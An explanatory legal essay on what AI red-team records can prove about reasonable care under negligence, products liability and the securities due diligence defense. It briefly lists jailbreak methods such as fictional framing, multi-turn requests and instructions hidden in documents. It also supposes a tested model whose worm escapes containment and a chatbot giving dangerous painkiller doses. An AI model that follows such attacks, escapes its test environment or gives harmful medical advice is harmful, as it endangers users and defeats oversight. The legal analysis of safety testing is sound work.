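# What adversarial testing of AI models can legally prove about reasonable care

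## Reasonable care, burden of proof and the red-team record

Red teaming, also known as adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail or cause harm in order to test it. According to the law firm CMS in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, the name comes from Cold War exercises in which the US military trained against simulated Soviet attacks, and it was used in cybersecurity before AI. Companies that build models (developers) now red-team them routinely, as do some companies that use models in their products or services (deployers). If a model later injures someone, the company may offer its test records in court as proof that it took reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the circumstances.

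No court is publicly known to have accepted or rejected a defense built on red-team records, so how much they could prove is unsettled. The closest developed law, under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, concerns banks that must investigate a company before selling its securities. The baseline for that comparison is ordinary accident law, which already applies to AI companies.

### Negligence and who must prove it

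A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by falling short of reasonable care, the plaintiff was harmed, and the breach caused the harm. The plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). Under California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), the plaintiff must likewise prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

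A duty of care is seldom hard to establish. The judge decides whether one exists, and the general rule is that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that frontier AI developers owe this duty to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, but that courts have hardly begun to define it for general-purpose models.

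The jury normally decides breach, and testing matters most on that question. The standard is objective. According to Choi, an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, so ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. The law would not expect that modeler to have adopted cutting-edge research that few people use. Under this standard, a red-teaming developer could hardly argue that it had never heard of a widely known attack, but it might fairly argue that an attack first appeared in a research paper the week before release.

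Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. Developers may argue on the first point that more safety work would have made no difference, and on the second that a malicious user hijacked the model in a way nobody could expect. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. The plaintiff must also have suffered actual harm. A reckless release that hurts nobody gives rise to no claim, and courts often turn away plaintiffs who have lost only money or suffered only distress.

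In an ordinary negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the developer was careless, and loses if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. The developer can offer a red-team record as evidence of its care, but it does not have to prove that it was careful. A defendant who raises an affirmative defense, by contrast, must plead and prove it. For instance, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), a defendant who blames the plaintiff's own carelessness must prove both that carelessness and its part in the harm. A developer therefore needs a due diligence defense in the strict sense only where a statute makes it liable unless it proves its diligence.

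### The Hand formula

The best-known test for what counts as too little care comes from a shipping case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

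Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a developer could run a $2 million test that would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 3% to 2%. The expected loss would fall by $5 million, from $15 million to $10 million, so skipping the test looks unreasonable. If the test cut the chance of harm by less than 0.4 percentage points, it would cost more than it would be expected to save.

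The arithmetic holds only if somebody acts on the results, because a test alone doesn't lower risk. If the repairs and the delay cost another $4 million, the full burden is $6 million, which exceeds the expected loss it would prevent. The source of the 3% is also unclear, since nobody has accident tables for a model that is three weeks old. Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no numbers into it. He reasoned from the crowded harbor, the short January days and the wartime traffic, and a jury in an AI case would probably have to reason in much the same way.

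The court also divided the losses according to what the attendant's absence had caused. It did not blame the absence for the barge's breaking loose, so the barge's owner could recover the collision damage in full. But an attendant on board would have found the leak and called the tugs, which could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. By the same logic, a missing test should count against a developer only for harm that the test would have helped to prevent. For example, a company's failure to test its model for dangerous medical advice does not cause a fraud.

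### Products liability

Negligence is about conduct. Products liability, the law on injuries from defective goods, is in principle about the thing sold. In 1970 a construction worker named Ray Barker leaped from a high-lift loader that seemed to be tipping, and falling lumber struck him. The jury found for the defendants. The California Supreme Court reversed, and Acting Chief Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, set out two ways of establishing that a design is defective:

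- **Consumer expectations.** The plaintiff proves that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
- **Risk and benefit.** The plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers.

The burden moves to the manufacturer in the second case because the evidence, such as the feasibility and cost of a safer design, is technical and mostly held by the manufacturer. Tobriner also stated explicitly that a manufacturer whose reasonable precautions might clear it of negligence can still be strictly liable if the jury concludes with hindsight that the design is unsafe.

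A red-team record therefore carries different weight under the two tests. Under the risk-benefit test, it is relevant to how likely and how grave the danger was, and whether a safer version was feasible. A thin record would hurt the developer, who carries the burden of proof on this test. Under the consumer-expectations test, the record may not help the defense at all. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) cite appellate rulings that a manufacturer may not answer this test with expert evidence on risks and benefits, and that the scientific community's knowledge of the danger is irrelevant. However, the judge must first decide whether ordinary users can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of the accident. They may well have such expectations about a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm, but it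 is harder to see what they would expect about a subtle flaw in generated code.

Other states differ. Under a model charge published by New Jersey Courts, the jury considers whether a reasonable safer design was available, and a manufacturer has a complete defense if it proves that the state of the art allowed no alternative. Choi thinks courts have drifted back toward reasonableness in most of products liability, which would make the two bodies of law less different than their names suggest.

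Whether an AI model is a "product" is also in dispute. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, which had argued that software cannot be a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. California judges have split over whether apps and social media are products. In one case, described in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court threw out the product claims against social media companies, but in March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, so a developer can defeat product claims and still be found negligent.

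### What a red-team exercise leaves behind

Companies run these exercises in different ways, but a thorough one goes through roughly six stages, each of which leaves something on file.

| Stage | What people do | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Set out who might misuse the model or come to harm from it, and how | Threat model, with the harms in and out of scope |
| Plan | Fix the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts and the grading rules | Test plan and version identifier |
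| Attack | Write hostile prompts, or run programs that generate them | Log of attempts and outputs |
| Grading | Mark each output as a pass or a failure | Grades, reasons and disagreements |
| Repair | Rank the failures, retrain the model or add filters, then attack again | Change log and retest results |
| Release decision | Weigh the remaining failures, then approve, restrict or delay release | Signed decision, with reasons and conditions |

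In the third stage, testers may ask for forbidden output directly, present the request as fiction, spread it over a dozen turns, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. What counts as forbidden depends on the threat model. CMS includes copyright infringement and breaches of data protection law along with harmful content. The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result.

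### One page, three uses

In an invented example, a developer tested version 4 of a health chatbot. One page of the record, dated March 3, covers 500 attempts in which testers posed as patients in pain and tried to make the model recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. Forty attempts (8%) succeeded. Engineers added a filter and the testers repeated all 500 attempts, of which five (1%) succeeded. The head of product approved release on condition that staff review real conversations after 30 days. In May, a user followed the chatbot's advice, took a dangerous dose and suffered liver damage.

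The developer can offer the page as evidence against breach, because it shows that the developer foresaw this danger, looked for it, spent money on it and cut the success rate by seven-eighths. That is a respectable defence, and the plaintiff still has the burden of proof. But a jury could find that a 1% success rate was too high for a drug that can destroy a liver, or that the exercise was for show. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork in place of safety.

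A statute could let a developer escape liability by proving that it tested the model before release and dealt reasonably with what it found. The same page would then help prove the defense, because it records the date, version, method and repair. But it doesn't record who graded the answers or why 1% was acceptable. In the negligence suit, the plaintiff would have to use those omissions to prove carelessness, whereas under the statute the developer would have to supply the missing information, and its defense might fail if it couldn't.

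The plaintiff's lawyer will want the page too, as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Two months before the injury, its own staff saw the repaired model recommend dangerous doses five times, and a manager released it anyway. If 10,000 people a day had conversations like the testers', a 1% failure rate would mean 100 dangerous answers daily. The developer would reply that the testers were trying to break the model and ordinary patients are not. That is a fair objection to the estimate, but it does little to show that the injury was unforeseeable. CMS sees a similar risk in the European Union, where a manufacturer's knowledge from red teaming that its tool gives harmful output may help make the tool "defective" under the revised Product Liability Directive.

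Declining to test is a poor way to avoid that knowledge. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer is plausibly liable if it releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse. Under Hand's inequality, skipping a cheap and obvious test would also count against the developer.

### Claims that good testing does not answer

Even an excellent red-team exercise covers only part of what a developer does. Under California's jury instruction on negligent products, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), a defendant may have been negligent in designing, manufacturing, supplying, installing, inspecting, repairing or renting the product. Red teaming is closest to inspecting, so a plaintiff who alleges careless design can concede that the tests were first-rate. In the painkiller case, the plaintiff might argue that the chatbot should never have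 given doses at all and should have sent people to a pharmacist. Five hundred attempts to break the chosen design would provide little evidence about whether it was a sensible choice.

Good testing can make the developer's position worse when the claim is that it failed to warn users. The company learned from the March 3 page that the model sometimes recommended dangerous doses even with the filter on, which its users didn't know. If the company told them nothing, the quality of its testing is no defense to that claim.

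A developer can also be careless in how it tests. In another scenario from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers assessing a model's capabilities prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A prudent developer would evaluate its model, but the company may be liable for doing so without adequate containment.

A red-team record describes one version of a model on certain days, but after release users keep finding new ways to use the model and the developer keeps changing it. *Carroll Towing*, a case about barges, offers only an analogy. The owner could say that the attendant had tied up the *Anna C* properly before he left. The Second Circuit held that this was not in all cases a sufficient answer to his unexcused absence during working hours, in a harbor where tugs were constantly moving barges. For the health chatbot, the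 equivalent of the attendant is the review of real conversations that the head of product ordered for the thirtieth day. If nobody carried out that review, the plaintiff can still have a case while accepting every figure on the March 3 page.

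## The due diligence defense and whether it fits an AI developer

Under Section 11, the banks that bring new shares and bonds to market must prove that they were careful, whereas in an ordinary negligence suit the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless. A company that sells securities to the public (the issuer) files a registration statement describing its business and finances. An underwriter, usually an investment bank, buys the securities for resale or helps to sell them. Section 11, now in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets a buyer sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact when it took effect. The buyer can sue the issuer and anyone else who signed the statement, the issuer's directors, every underwriter, and any accountant, engineer or other expert who agreed to be named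 as having prepared part of it.

Terrell (2024), in *Section 11 in Review*, explains that the buyer need not prove that anyone intended to deceive them, that they relied on the false statement, or that it caused their loss. Congress wrote these rules after a decade in which half of the $50 billion of new securities offered proved worthless, according to Greene (1981), in *Determining the Responsibilities of Underwriters Distributing Securities within an Integrated Disclosure System*. Greene, then a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes that Congress added the due diligence defense to protect people other than the issuer from liability for errors that survive a careful investigation.

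### The elements of the defense

To use the defense in Section 11(b)(3), a defendant must prove that, for most of the registration statement, it "had, after reasonable investigation, reasonable ground to believe and did believe" that the contents were true and that nothing material was missing.

The defense first requires that the defendant actually investigated. Terrell points out that being unaware of any falsehood is not enough. Under the statute's wording, a bank that looked at nothing has no defense, even if a thorough search would have found nothing. Courts have been working out what makes an investigation reasonable since *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* in 1968.

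The investigation must also have given the defendant reasonable ground for its belief. A bank can spend months on a company's files and still fail this requirement if the files contradicted the company's figures. Actual belief is a separate, subjective element. If the bank's own staff thought the figures were wrong, the defense fails even if an outsider reading the same files would have found the figures convincing.

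The court judges all of this as of the date the relevant part of the registration statement took effect. For an underwriter who joins the offering later, Section 11(d) uses the day it joined.

Section 11(c) judges both the investigation and the grounds for belief by the reasonableness "required of a prudent man in the management of his own property." The original 1933 act required the care of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to look after another person's interests. The investment industry protested that nobody could safely sell securities under such a law. Congress replaced the fiduciary standard with the prudent man standard in 1934.

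The defense is easier to establish for the parts of the statement that rest on a named expert's authority, such as audited accounts. For those parts, the defendant needs to prove only that it did not believe them untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

The due diligence defense would protect an accurate report of test results far better than a claim that a model is safe, because the element of belief would be demanding for a developer. Suppose the health chatbot's developer had published the sentence "Version 4 does not recommend dangerous doses of painkillers," and a court treated it like a line in a registration statement. Two rounds of 500 attempts would be good evidence of an investigation. But the second round produced five dangerous answers, which gave the company strong reason to think the sentence was false, so the defense would fail on the element of belief. If the company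 had instead published the result itself, five dangerous answers in 500 hostile attempts, the same test record would support every element of the defense.

### Reasonable care under Section 12(a)(2)

Section 12(a)(2) applies to people who sell securities using a false or misleading prospectus (the document that goes to buyers) or a misleading oral communication. The buyer can return the security and recover the price with interest. The seller avoids liability by proving that it did not know of the falsehood and "in the exercise of reasonable care could not have known" of it. The section does not separately require an investigation or set a separate rule for experts, and it does not exclude issuers from this defense.

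Judges disagree about whether the reasonable care defense in Section 12(a)(2) is easier to prove than the due diligence defense in Section 11. Judge Denise Cote held in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004) that Section 12(a)(2) is less demanding, and the SEC has taken the same view. Other courts have analyzed the two defenses together. The Second Circuit left the question open in *Fed. Hous. Fin. Agency v. Nomura Holding Am., Inc* (2017), a case about two banks that had sold certificates backed by badly checked mortgages. It also left open whether a seller that had investigated nothing could use the Section 12(a)(2) defense.

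The Second Circuit said reasonable care depends on the nature of the transaction, the defendant's role in it, any warning signs the defendant knew of and how it responded, and the practices of the industry. It considered the warning signs perhaps the most important factor, and industry practice persuasive but not decisive. A negligence jury would similarly want to know whether people would use a model for medical advice or for crosswords, whether the defendant built it or only hosted it, what went wrong in early tests, and what competitors test for.

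In 1982, the SEC adopted a longer list for Section 11, known as Rule 176. The rule lists eight factors (SEC, 2014) and still appeared in the 2024 edition (SEC, 2024). No rule applies these factors to AI, so the right-hand column below is an analogy.

| Factor in Rule 176 | Possible counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Type of issuer | An established developer or a newcomer |
| Type of security | A medical chatbot or a spelling tool |
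| Type of person sued | A deployer, a hosting company or an individual executive |
| Office held, for an officer | Head of safety or head of sales |
| Other ties to the issuer, for a director | A director who also advises the developer on its research |
| Reasonable reliance on people whose jobs should have told them the facts | An executive's reliance on the red team's report |
| An underwriter's arrangement, role and access to information | Whether a deployer can inspect the test logs or only send prompts |
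| Responsibility for an earlier document that the statement incorporates | Whether a deployer helped to write the safety report that it repeats |

Terrell describes the result as a "sliding scale" on which a court expects more diligence from people with more central roles and better access to information. A developer has the most central role and the best access, so on this scale a court would expect the most diligence from it.

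### Four premises

A developer who wanted to use its red-team record as an underwriter uses its investigation would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The law makes the developer liable unless it shows that it was diligent.
2. By releasing the model, the developer vouches for something on which other people rely.
3. It vouches for a definite claim, which testing can check.
4. There is a date on which to judge whether the checking was good enough.

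The first premise is mostly false, since a negligence plaintiff must prove carelessness, and even California's risk-benefit test doesn't require the manufacturer to prove diligence. Only a statute can make the premise true, and Texas has partly done so by creating a defense for companies that discover a violation through their own testing. Without such a statute, a developer that pleaded due diligence would take on a burden of proof it doesn't otherwise have. The securities cases may help plaintiffs more than developers, because they describe in detail investigations that fell short.

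The second is stronger. Cote quotes the SEC's view that an underwriter who joins an offering "impliedly represents" that it has investigated to professional standards, and that investors properly rely on this. AI developers make representations too. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, notes that many have made voluntary commitments to governments to guard against models that commit fraud and similar wrongs. Ramakrishnan treats these commitments as one ground for a wider duty of care, but concedes that a victim could hardly show reliance on one. Products liability grew partly out of the idea that a seller implicitly represents its goods as fit for use.

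But the two bodies of law protect different people. Section 11 protects buyers of the security, and a patient who follows a chatbot's advice is in a fairly similar position. Even if no one vouched for the model, tort law also protects people who relied on nothing the developer said and may never have heard of the company, such as the owner of a computer infected by an escaped worm.

The third premise is the weakest. In *Nomura*, the banks had told buyers that the mortgages generally met the lenders' own criteria. The Second Circuit stressed that the relevant facts were "static and knowable" because, by the time the banks wrote the offering documents, the lenders had either followed their criteria or not. The court distinguished such facts from a forecast that turns out to be wrong. A claim that a model is safe is much closer to a forecast, because its truth depends on what millions of people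 will type into the model. The developer can instead make statements about the past, such as which version it tested, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. Those statements can be checked, but they are much narrower than the question in an injury case.

Even a narrow statement can mislead by omission, and the Section 11 defense requires a reasonable belief that nothing material is missing. If the chatbot company published its 1% failure rate for one painkiller without mentioning that nobody had tested insulin, the defense could fail even if every number was right.

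The fourth premise holds for the decision to release. A model's release date works much like the effective date of a registration statement. Judging the developer's search as of that date guards against hindsight, since an attack invented in June cannot show that a search in March was careless. Section 11(d) also suggests how to treat parties who become involved after release. If a clinic builds a service on version 4 in September, a court could ask what a prudent clinic would have found by September. The comparison fails for the developer's conduct after release, because each substantial update to the model would need its own date and investigation.

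### The developer as issuer

A more basic objection is that Section 11(b) offers its defenses only to a "person, other than the issuer." Greene explains that an issuer can contest what the buyer has to prove, or prove that the buyer knew of the falsehood, but has no other defense against liability. An issuer is therefore liable if its accounts were materially false, no matter how carefully it investigated them.

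A developer closely resembles an issuer. It makes the product, holds nearly all the information about it, writes the public description and collects the revenue. Greene cites the scholar Ernest Folk's observation that liability under Section 11 roughly follows a person's power to influence the contents of the registration statement and how much buyers would rely on that person's authority. The developer has the most influence over the public description of its model, and its authority is what buyers would rely on most.

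The underwriter's investigation also provides an outside check that self-testing can't. The Second Circuit observed that unaffiliated underwriters are often the only adversarial parties in a securities distribution. They examine another company's claims and can refuse to sell its securities. An internal red team is adversarial toward the model, but its members work for the company that wants to release it. If a developer relies on Section 11, an opponent can therefore respond that Congress considered a party in the developer's position and denied it the defense.

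This seems right as an objection to borrowing the Section 11 defense itself. It is a weaker objection to the wider use of securities law, for two reasons.

The first is Section 12(a)(2), whose reasonable care defense is open to any defendant. Nomura could raise it even though it had acted as sponsor, occasional underwriter and "depositor," the entity that is formally the issuer of such certificates. The court examined Nomura's checks in detail and found them inadequate. It also said that those closest to the securities, such as issuers, may have to take more care because they are more likely to learn the material facts. This is a better model for a developer than Section 11 because the developer's testing counts, although the standard is high.

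The second reason is the size of the liability. Section 11(g) caps a buyer's recovery at the price at which the security was offered to the public, so an issuer's strict liability resembles a duty to give refunds. A developer whose model injures someone faces damages unrelated to the price of a subscription. The strict rule for issuers is therefore weak evidence of what the rule for bodily injury should be. Products liability law does impose strict liability for injuries, but for different reasons.

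The objection also doesn't rule out the defense for individuals inside the company, because Section 11 denies it to the issuer but allows it to the issuer's directors and officers. Terrell thinks they can presumably rely to some extent on information from internal controls that the company has set up properly, maintained consistently and tested rigorously. By analogy, a red-team record might help a developer's head of product, if sued individually, more than it would help the developer.

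### Closer matches for the underwriter

Of the other companies involved with a model, the deployer is most like an underwriter. A chain of clinics that offers patients another company's chatbot under the chain's own trusted name did not build the model but can test it before offering it. However, the deployer often lacks an underwriter's leverage. An underwriter can demand documents and hold up the securities offering until it gets them, whereas a small deployer may be able to do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Rule 176 would allow for that, since it makes the availability of information relevant. But a deployer that retrains the model and writes its own instructions for it begins to look like the issuer of a new product.

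A distributor, such as an online marketplace that lists hundreds of models, would have to do less. Greene notes that the Securities Act's definition of an underwriter excludes sellers who earn only the usual commission, so they are liable only under Section 12. A marketplace that charges a standard fee would similarly owe reasonable care, which may not require a full investigation.

Outside evaluators resemble the accountants. Under Section 11, an expert is liable only for the part of the registration statement made on the expert's authority, and has a due diligence defense for that part. Similarly, an evaluator who tested a model for help with cyberattacks would be liable only for its findings on cyberattacks. However, Ramakrishnan questions the evaluators' independence. Alumni of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading outside red-teaming organizations, some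 probably still hold shares in their old employers, and the organizations depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models. Underwriters also have a financial interest in the deal, but Congress made them liable to give them an incentive to investigate carefully, which an evaluator without comparable liability lacks.

Insurers fit least well, although they also employ people called underwriters. An insurer might red-team a model before setting a premium, but it does so for its own benefit and makes no promise to the model's users. Any duty to pay comes from its contract, whether or not it investigated, so a due diligence defense would not help it. Cote notes that Congress specifically rejected the idea of securities underwriters as insurers.

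### Borrowing the standard without the burden

Case law on the due diligence defense can inform negligence cases because the two standards of conduct are closely related. Section 11 refers to a prudent man and negligence law to a reasonably prudent person. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court described Section 11 as creating a cause of action based on negligent behavior. The burden of proof differs, since a defendant using the due diligence defense has to prove diligence, while a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness.

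The Second Circuit went further in *Nomura*. Congress had not defined reasonable care in Section 12, so the court looked partly to common-law principles. It quoted a leading torts treatise and followed Learned Hand, the judge in *Carroll Towing*, on industry custom. If tort law helps determine what a careful bank does, a tort court could reasonably look to the bank cases when deciding what careful checking involves.

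A tort court would not have to follow the due diligence cases. The Second Circuit used tort law to interpret a securities statute, but that does not require tort courts to draw on securities law. The cases are also about whether statements were true, while most AI injury suits will be about what a model did. A tort court could still usefully borrow their reasoning about the quality of an investigation: how much the investigator examined, how it chose what to examine, and what it did about bad results.

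The burden of proof still affects who wins. The banks in *Nomura* had to prove reasonable care, and they lost that defense before trial because no reasonable jury could have found in their favor. A developer whose testing was as poor as the banks' diligence might win a negligence suit if the plaintiff could not find an expert to explain what a prudent developer would have done.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

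Ramakrishnan has proposed a change to negligence law that would narrow this gap. To prove breach, a plaintiff must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the defendant was careless, or the judge ends the case. The plaintiff must then persuade the jury. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine, proof that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would satisfy the first requirement by itself. The jury could then find a breach without expert testimony or any further evidence of how the developer had acted.

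The proposal extends two existing rules. In many states, a clear malfunction can already serve as circumstantial evidence that a product was defective. Negligence law has the older doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident. One version of the doctrine depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks exclusive control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. The other version depends on whether such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position. This version is more promising but gives courts little guidance about models.

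Ramakrishnan therefore offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model malfunctions under the first if it behaves much as a human agent might and the behavior would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it. It malfunctions under the second if it violates a clear or concrete safety expectation of its users or third parties. Both would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. The second would probably cover the chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A subtle flaw in generated code might meet neither definition, in which case the plaintiff would still need an expert.

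| | Negligence today | With the malfunction doctrine | Section 11, for an underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must show to put the defendant's care in issue | Evidence of careless conduct | A clear malfunction | A material falsehood or omission |
| If nobody offers evidence about the defendant's care | The plaintiff normally loses | The jury may find for either side | The defendant loses |
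| If the evidence of care is evenly balanced | The plaintiff loses | The plaintiff loses | The defendant loses |

The doctrine would thus bring negligence closer to Section 11, though the developer would still have no formal duty to prove its care. After a clear malfunction, however, it would take a serious risk by offering the jury no evidence of care, and its red-team record would be the natural evidence to offer.

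The main practical argument for the change is that developers have most of the expertise. Injured people may struggle to find qualified witnesses who will testify against the industry, because outside experts have social, professional and financial ties to AI companies. A developer could object that even a careful company's model will sometimes misbehave badly, so a malfunction is poor evidence of carelessness. This objection has some force, particularly for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Ramakrishnan's proposal would let the developer make that argument to a jury, but not use it to keep the case from reaching one.

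Section 11 gives underwriters an incentive to investigate because they forfeit their defense if they don't. Neither version of negligence would give AI developers the same incentive. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing harm they may have caused, and doubts that courts can fix this by adjusting negligence rules. One remedy in the article is for legislatures to add extra damages when a developer is liable for an injury and had not hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk.

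## What counts as a reasonable investigation

Congress wrote the due diligence defense in 1933, but no court explained in detail what a reasonable investigation involved until Judge McLean did so in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a suit over the company's bonds.

BarChris's annual sales grew from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960, but it was always short of cash because it had to spend heavily on building each bowling alley before receiving most of the price. In May 1961 it sold bonds to the public through eight underwriters led by Drexel & Co., and seventeen months later it filed for bankruptcy.

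### Good questions and one day of checking

BarChris reported in its prospectus that it had $6,905,000 of unfilled orders, against $2,875,000 a year earlier. The true figure was at most $2,415,000, so orders had fallen. Nearly half of the excess came from six undated contracts with purchasers that did not exist. Each contract referred to attached specifications and a first payment, but nobody had attached specifications or paid anything. BarChris's staff lawyer had told his colleagues that the contracts were unenforceable.

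In March 1961 Coleman, the Drexel partner in charge, and Ballard, the underwriters' lawyer, went through drafts of the prospectus with BarChris's representatives at three long meetings. Ballard insisted that the figure for orders be "hard and fast," not "puffy," and BarChris's treasurer, Kircher, and its outside lawyer, Grant, agreed. The underwriters also asked whether BarChris operated any alleys itself and whether it built alleys without a customer. Kircher answered no to both questions, and both answers were false.

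Almost nobody compared the answers with BarChris's files. Ballard's junior associate, Stanton, spent one day, April 24, at the company's office, mostly reading directors' minutes. Ballard had also told him to look at the major contracts, but the staff lawyer said there was no file of them. The only one Stanton could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. He examined no customer contracts or accounting records. He noticed that minutes of the executive committee were missing, but Kircher said those meetings had covered "routine matters," and Ballard accepted this. Kircher had complete notes of the meetings, and Ballard could have learned from them that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

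Grant, who was also a director, did little better. He drafted the prospectus largely by copying earlier ones, which McLean called a "scissors and paste-pot job." Statements that had been accurate in January were inaccurate by May. Grant knew that unfilled orders meant firm commitments, but he never asked to see the contracts.

### Why the underwriters had to verify

McLean accepted that the underwriters believed the prospectus, but held that they had no reasonable ground for believing it. Congress had made underwriters liable in order to protect investors. If an underwriter could escape liability by repeating whatever the company's managers told it, that liability would give investors no protection.

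McLean rejected the underwriters' argument that they could rely on BarChris's officers because New York law let directors do so. Directors entrust officers with managing the details, but the underwriters had not chosen these officers, who wanted them to sell the bonds, so their interests were in a sense opposed. The underwriters therefore had a duty to verify what the officers told them even if they suspected no one of lying. In discussing Grant, McLean observed that honest people also make mistakes, and that the way to prevent them is to "test oral information by examining the original written record."

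McLean declined to say how far verification must go in every case, calling it a matter of judgment. He did not need to find the exact line because the underwriters' lawyers had made "almost no attempt" to verify. His discussion of Grant comes closest to a general guide. It says that requiring a full audit would be unreasonable, but requiring a check of matters that are easy to verify would not. Reading the contracts behind a $6.9 million figure is an easy check. The lack of a fixed rule leaves companies unsure when they have done enough, but a list of tests fixed by a court would go out of date quickly in AI because models and attacks keep changing.

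Drexel could not blame its lawyers, because it had delegated factual checking to them and was bound by their failure. The other seven underwriters, which had done nothing except rely on Drexel and the lawyers, also lost.

All eight nevertheless kept their defense for the audited 1960 figures, some of which were also materially wrong. Those figures were an "expertised" portion of the prospectus because they were made on the authority of the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, so the easier test for experts' statements applied. Kircher lost even that defense, because he knew facts that contradicted the accounts. Some defendants argued that the whole prospectus was expertised because the lawyers were experts too, but McLean rejected this.

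The Seventh Circuit later took a stricter view of audited accounts. According to *Underwriters Due Diligence* (1980), a memo from the law firm Wachtell Lipton to its clients, the court held that an underwriter selling a company's short-term debt had to investigate possible fraud and could not meet that duty merely by relying on certified accounts.

### The auditor's written program

Peat, Marwick was itself the expert, so it could not rely on one and had to prove that it had reasonably investigated its own figures. It had given most of the work to Berardi, who was about thirty, was not yet a certified public accountant, knew nothing about the bowling industry and had never been the senior accountant on a job.

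Berardi finished the audit in February 1961. In May he spent 20½ hours on a shorter review to check whether anything had happened since the end of 1960 that made the audited figures misleading. McLean found that Peat, Marwick's written program for this review met generally accepted auditing standards.

| Step in the written program | What Berardi did |
|---|---|
| Review the minutes of stockholders, directors and committees | Read only the board minutes he was given, and did not know that an executive committee existed |
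| Review the more important financial records | Looked at one, a trial balance that BarChris had prepared |
| Inquire about changes in material contracts | Got a list of contracts from BarChris's controller, but read none of them |
| Inquire about newly discovered liabilities | Accepted the controller's assurance |

Berardi discovered none of the errors about 1961. The controller's list gave prices for some jobs but not for the six with nonexistent purchasers, and he did not ask why. He noted that BarChris was in a "tight cash position" and accepted the explanation that this was temporary, but the company was holding back checks because it had no money to cover them.

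McLean rejected the defense because Berardi had skipped some of the program's steps, had spent too little time and, most important, had been too easily satisfied with "glib answers." The last reason also points to a weakness in the program. Several steps required Berardi only to inquire, which he did, but that was not enough once he had seen signs of trouble.

By analogy, a developer's test plan can become evidence against it. Suppose the plan calls for long conversations in six languages, but the logs contain only single prompts in English. The plaintiff no longer needs to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have tested long conversations, because the developer's own plan called for it. Having no plan isn't safer, since the court would have measured Berardi's two days against the standards of his profession even without the program. And not every departure from a plan is careless.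 A test lead has a good reason to drop the voice attacks if the model has no voice mode, but not if the release date has arrived.

### Errors that a careful auditor could miss

McLean found Berardi's investigation of one item reasonable even though Berardi had missed an error. BarChris had counted $150,000 from an extension called Howard Lanes Annex as a sale, although it had kept the building and leased it out. Berardi had seen a contract, nobody had told him about the lease, and there was no evidence of any record that would have alerted him.

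The cash figure was similar. Just before the end of 1960, a finance company released about $147,000 it held as security, on condition that it got the money back by mid-January. BarChris used $145,000 of it to make its bank balance look healthier. Berardi confirmed the balance with the bank, and it was correct. He would have had to read BarChris's correspondence to discover the condition, and McLean thought it unreasonable to expect him to read all of it when he had no reason to suspect anything.

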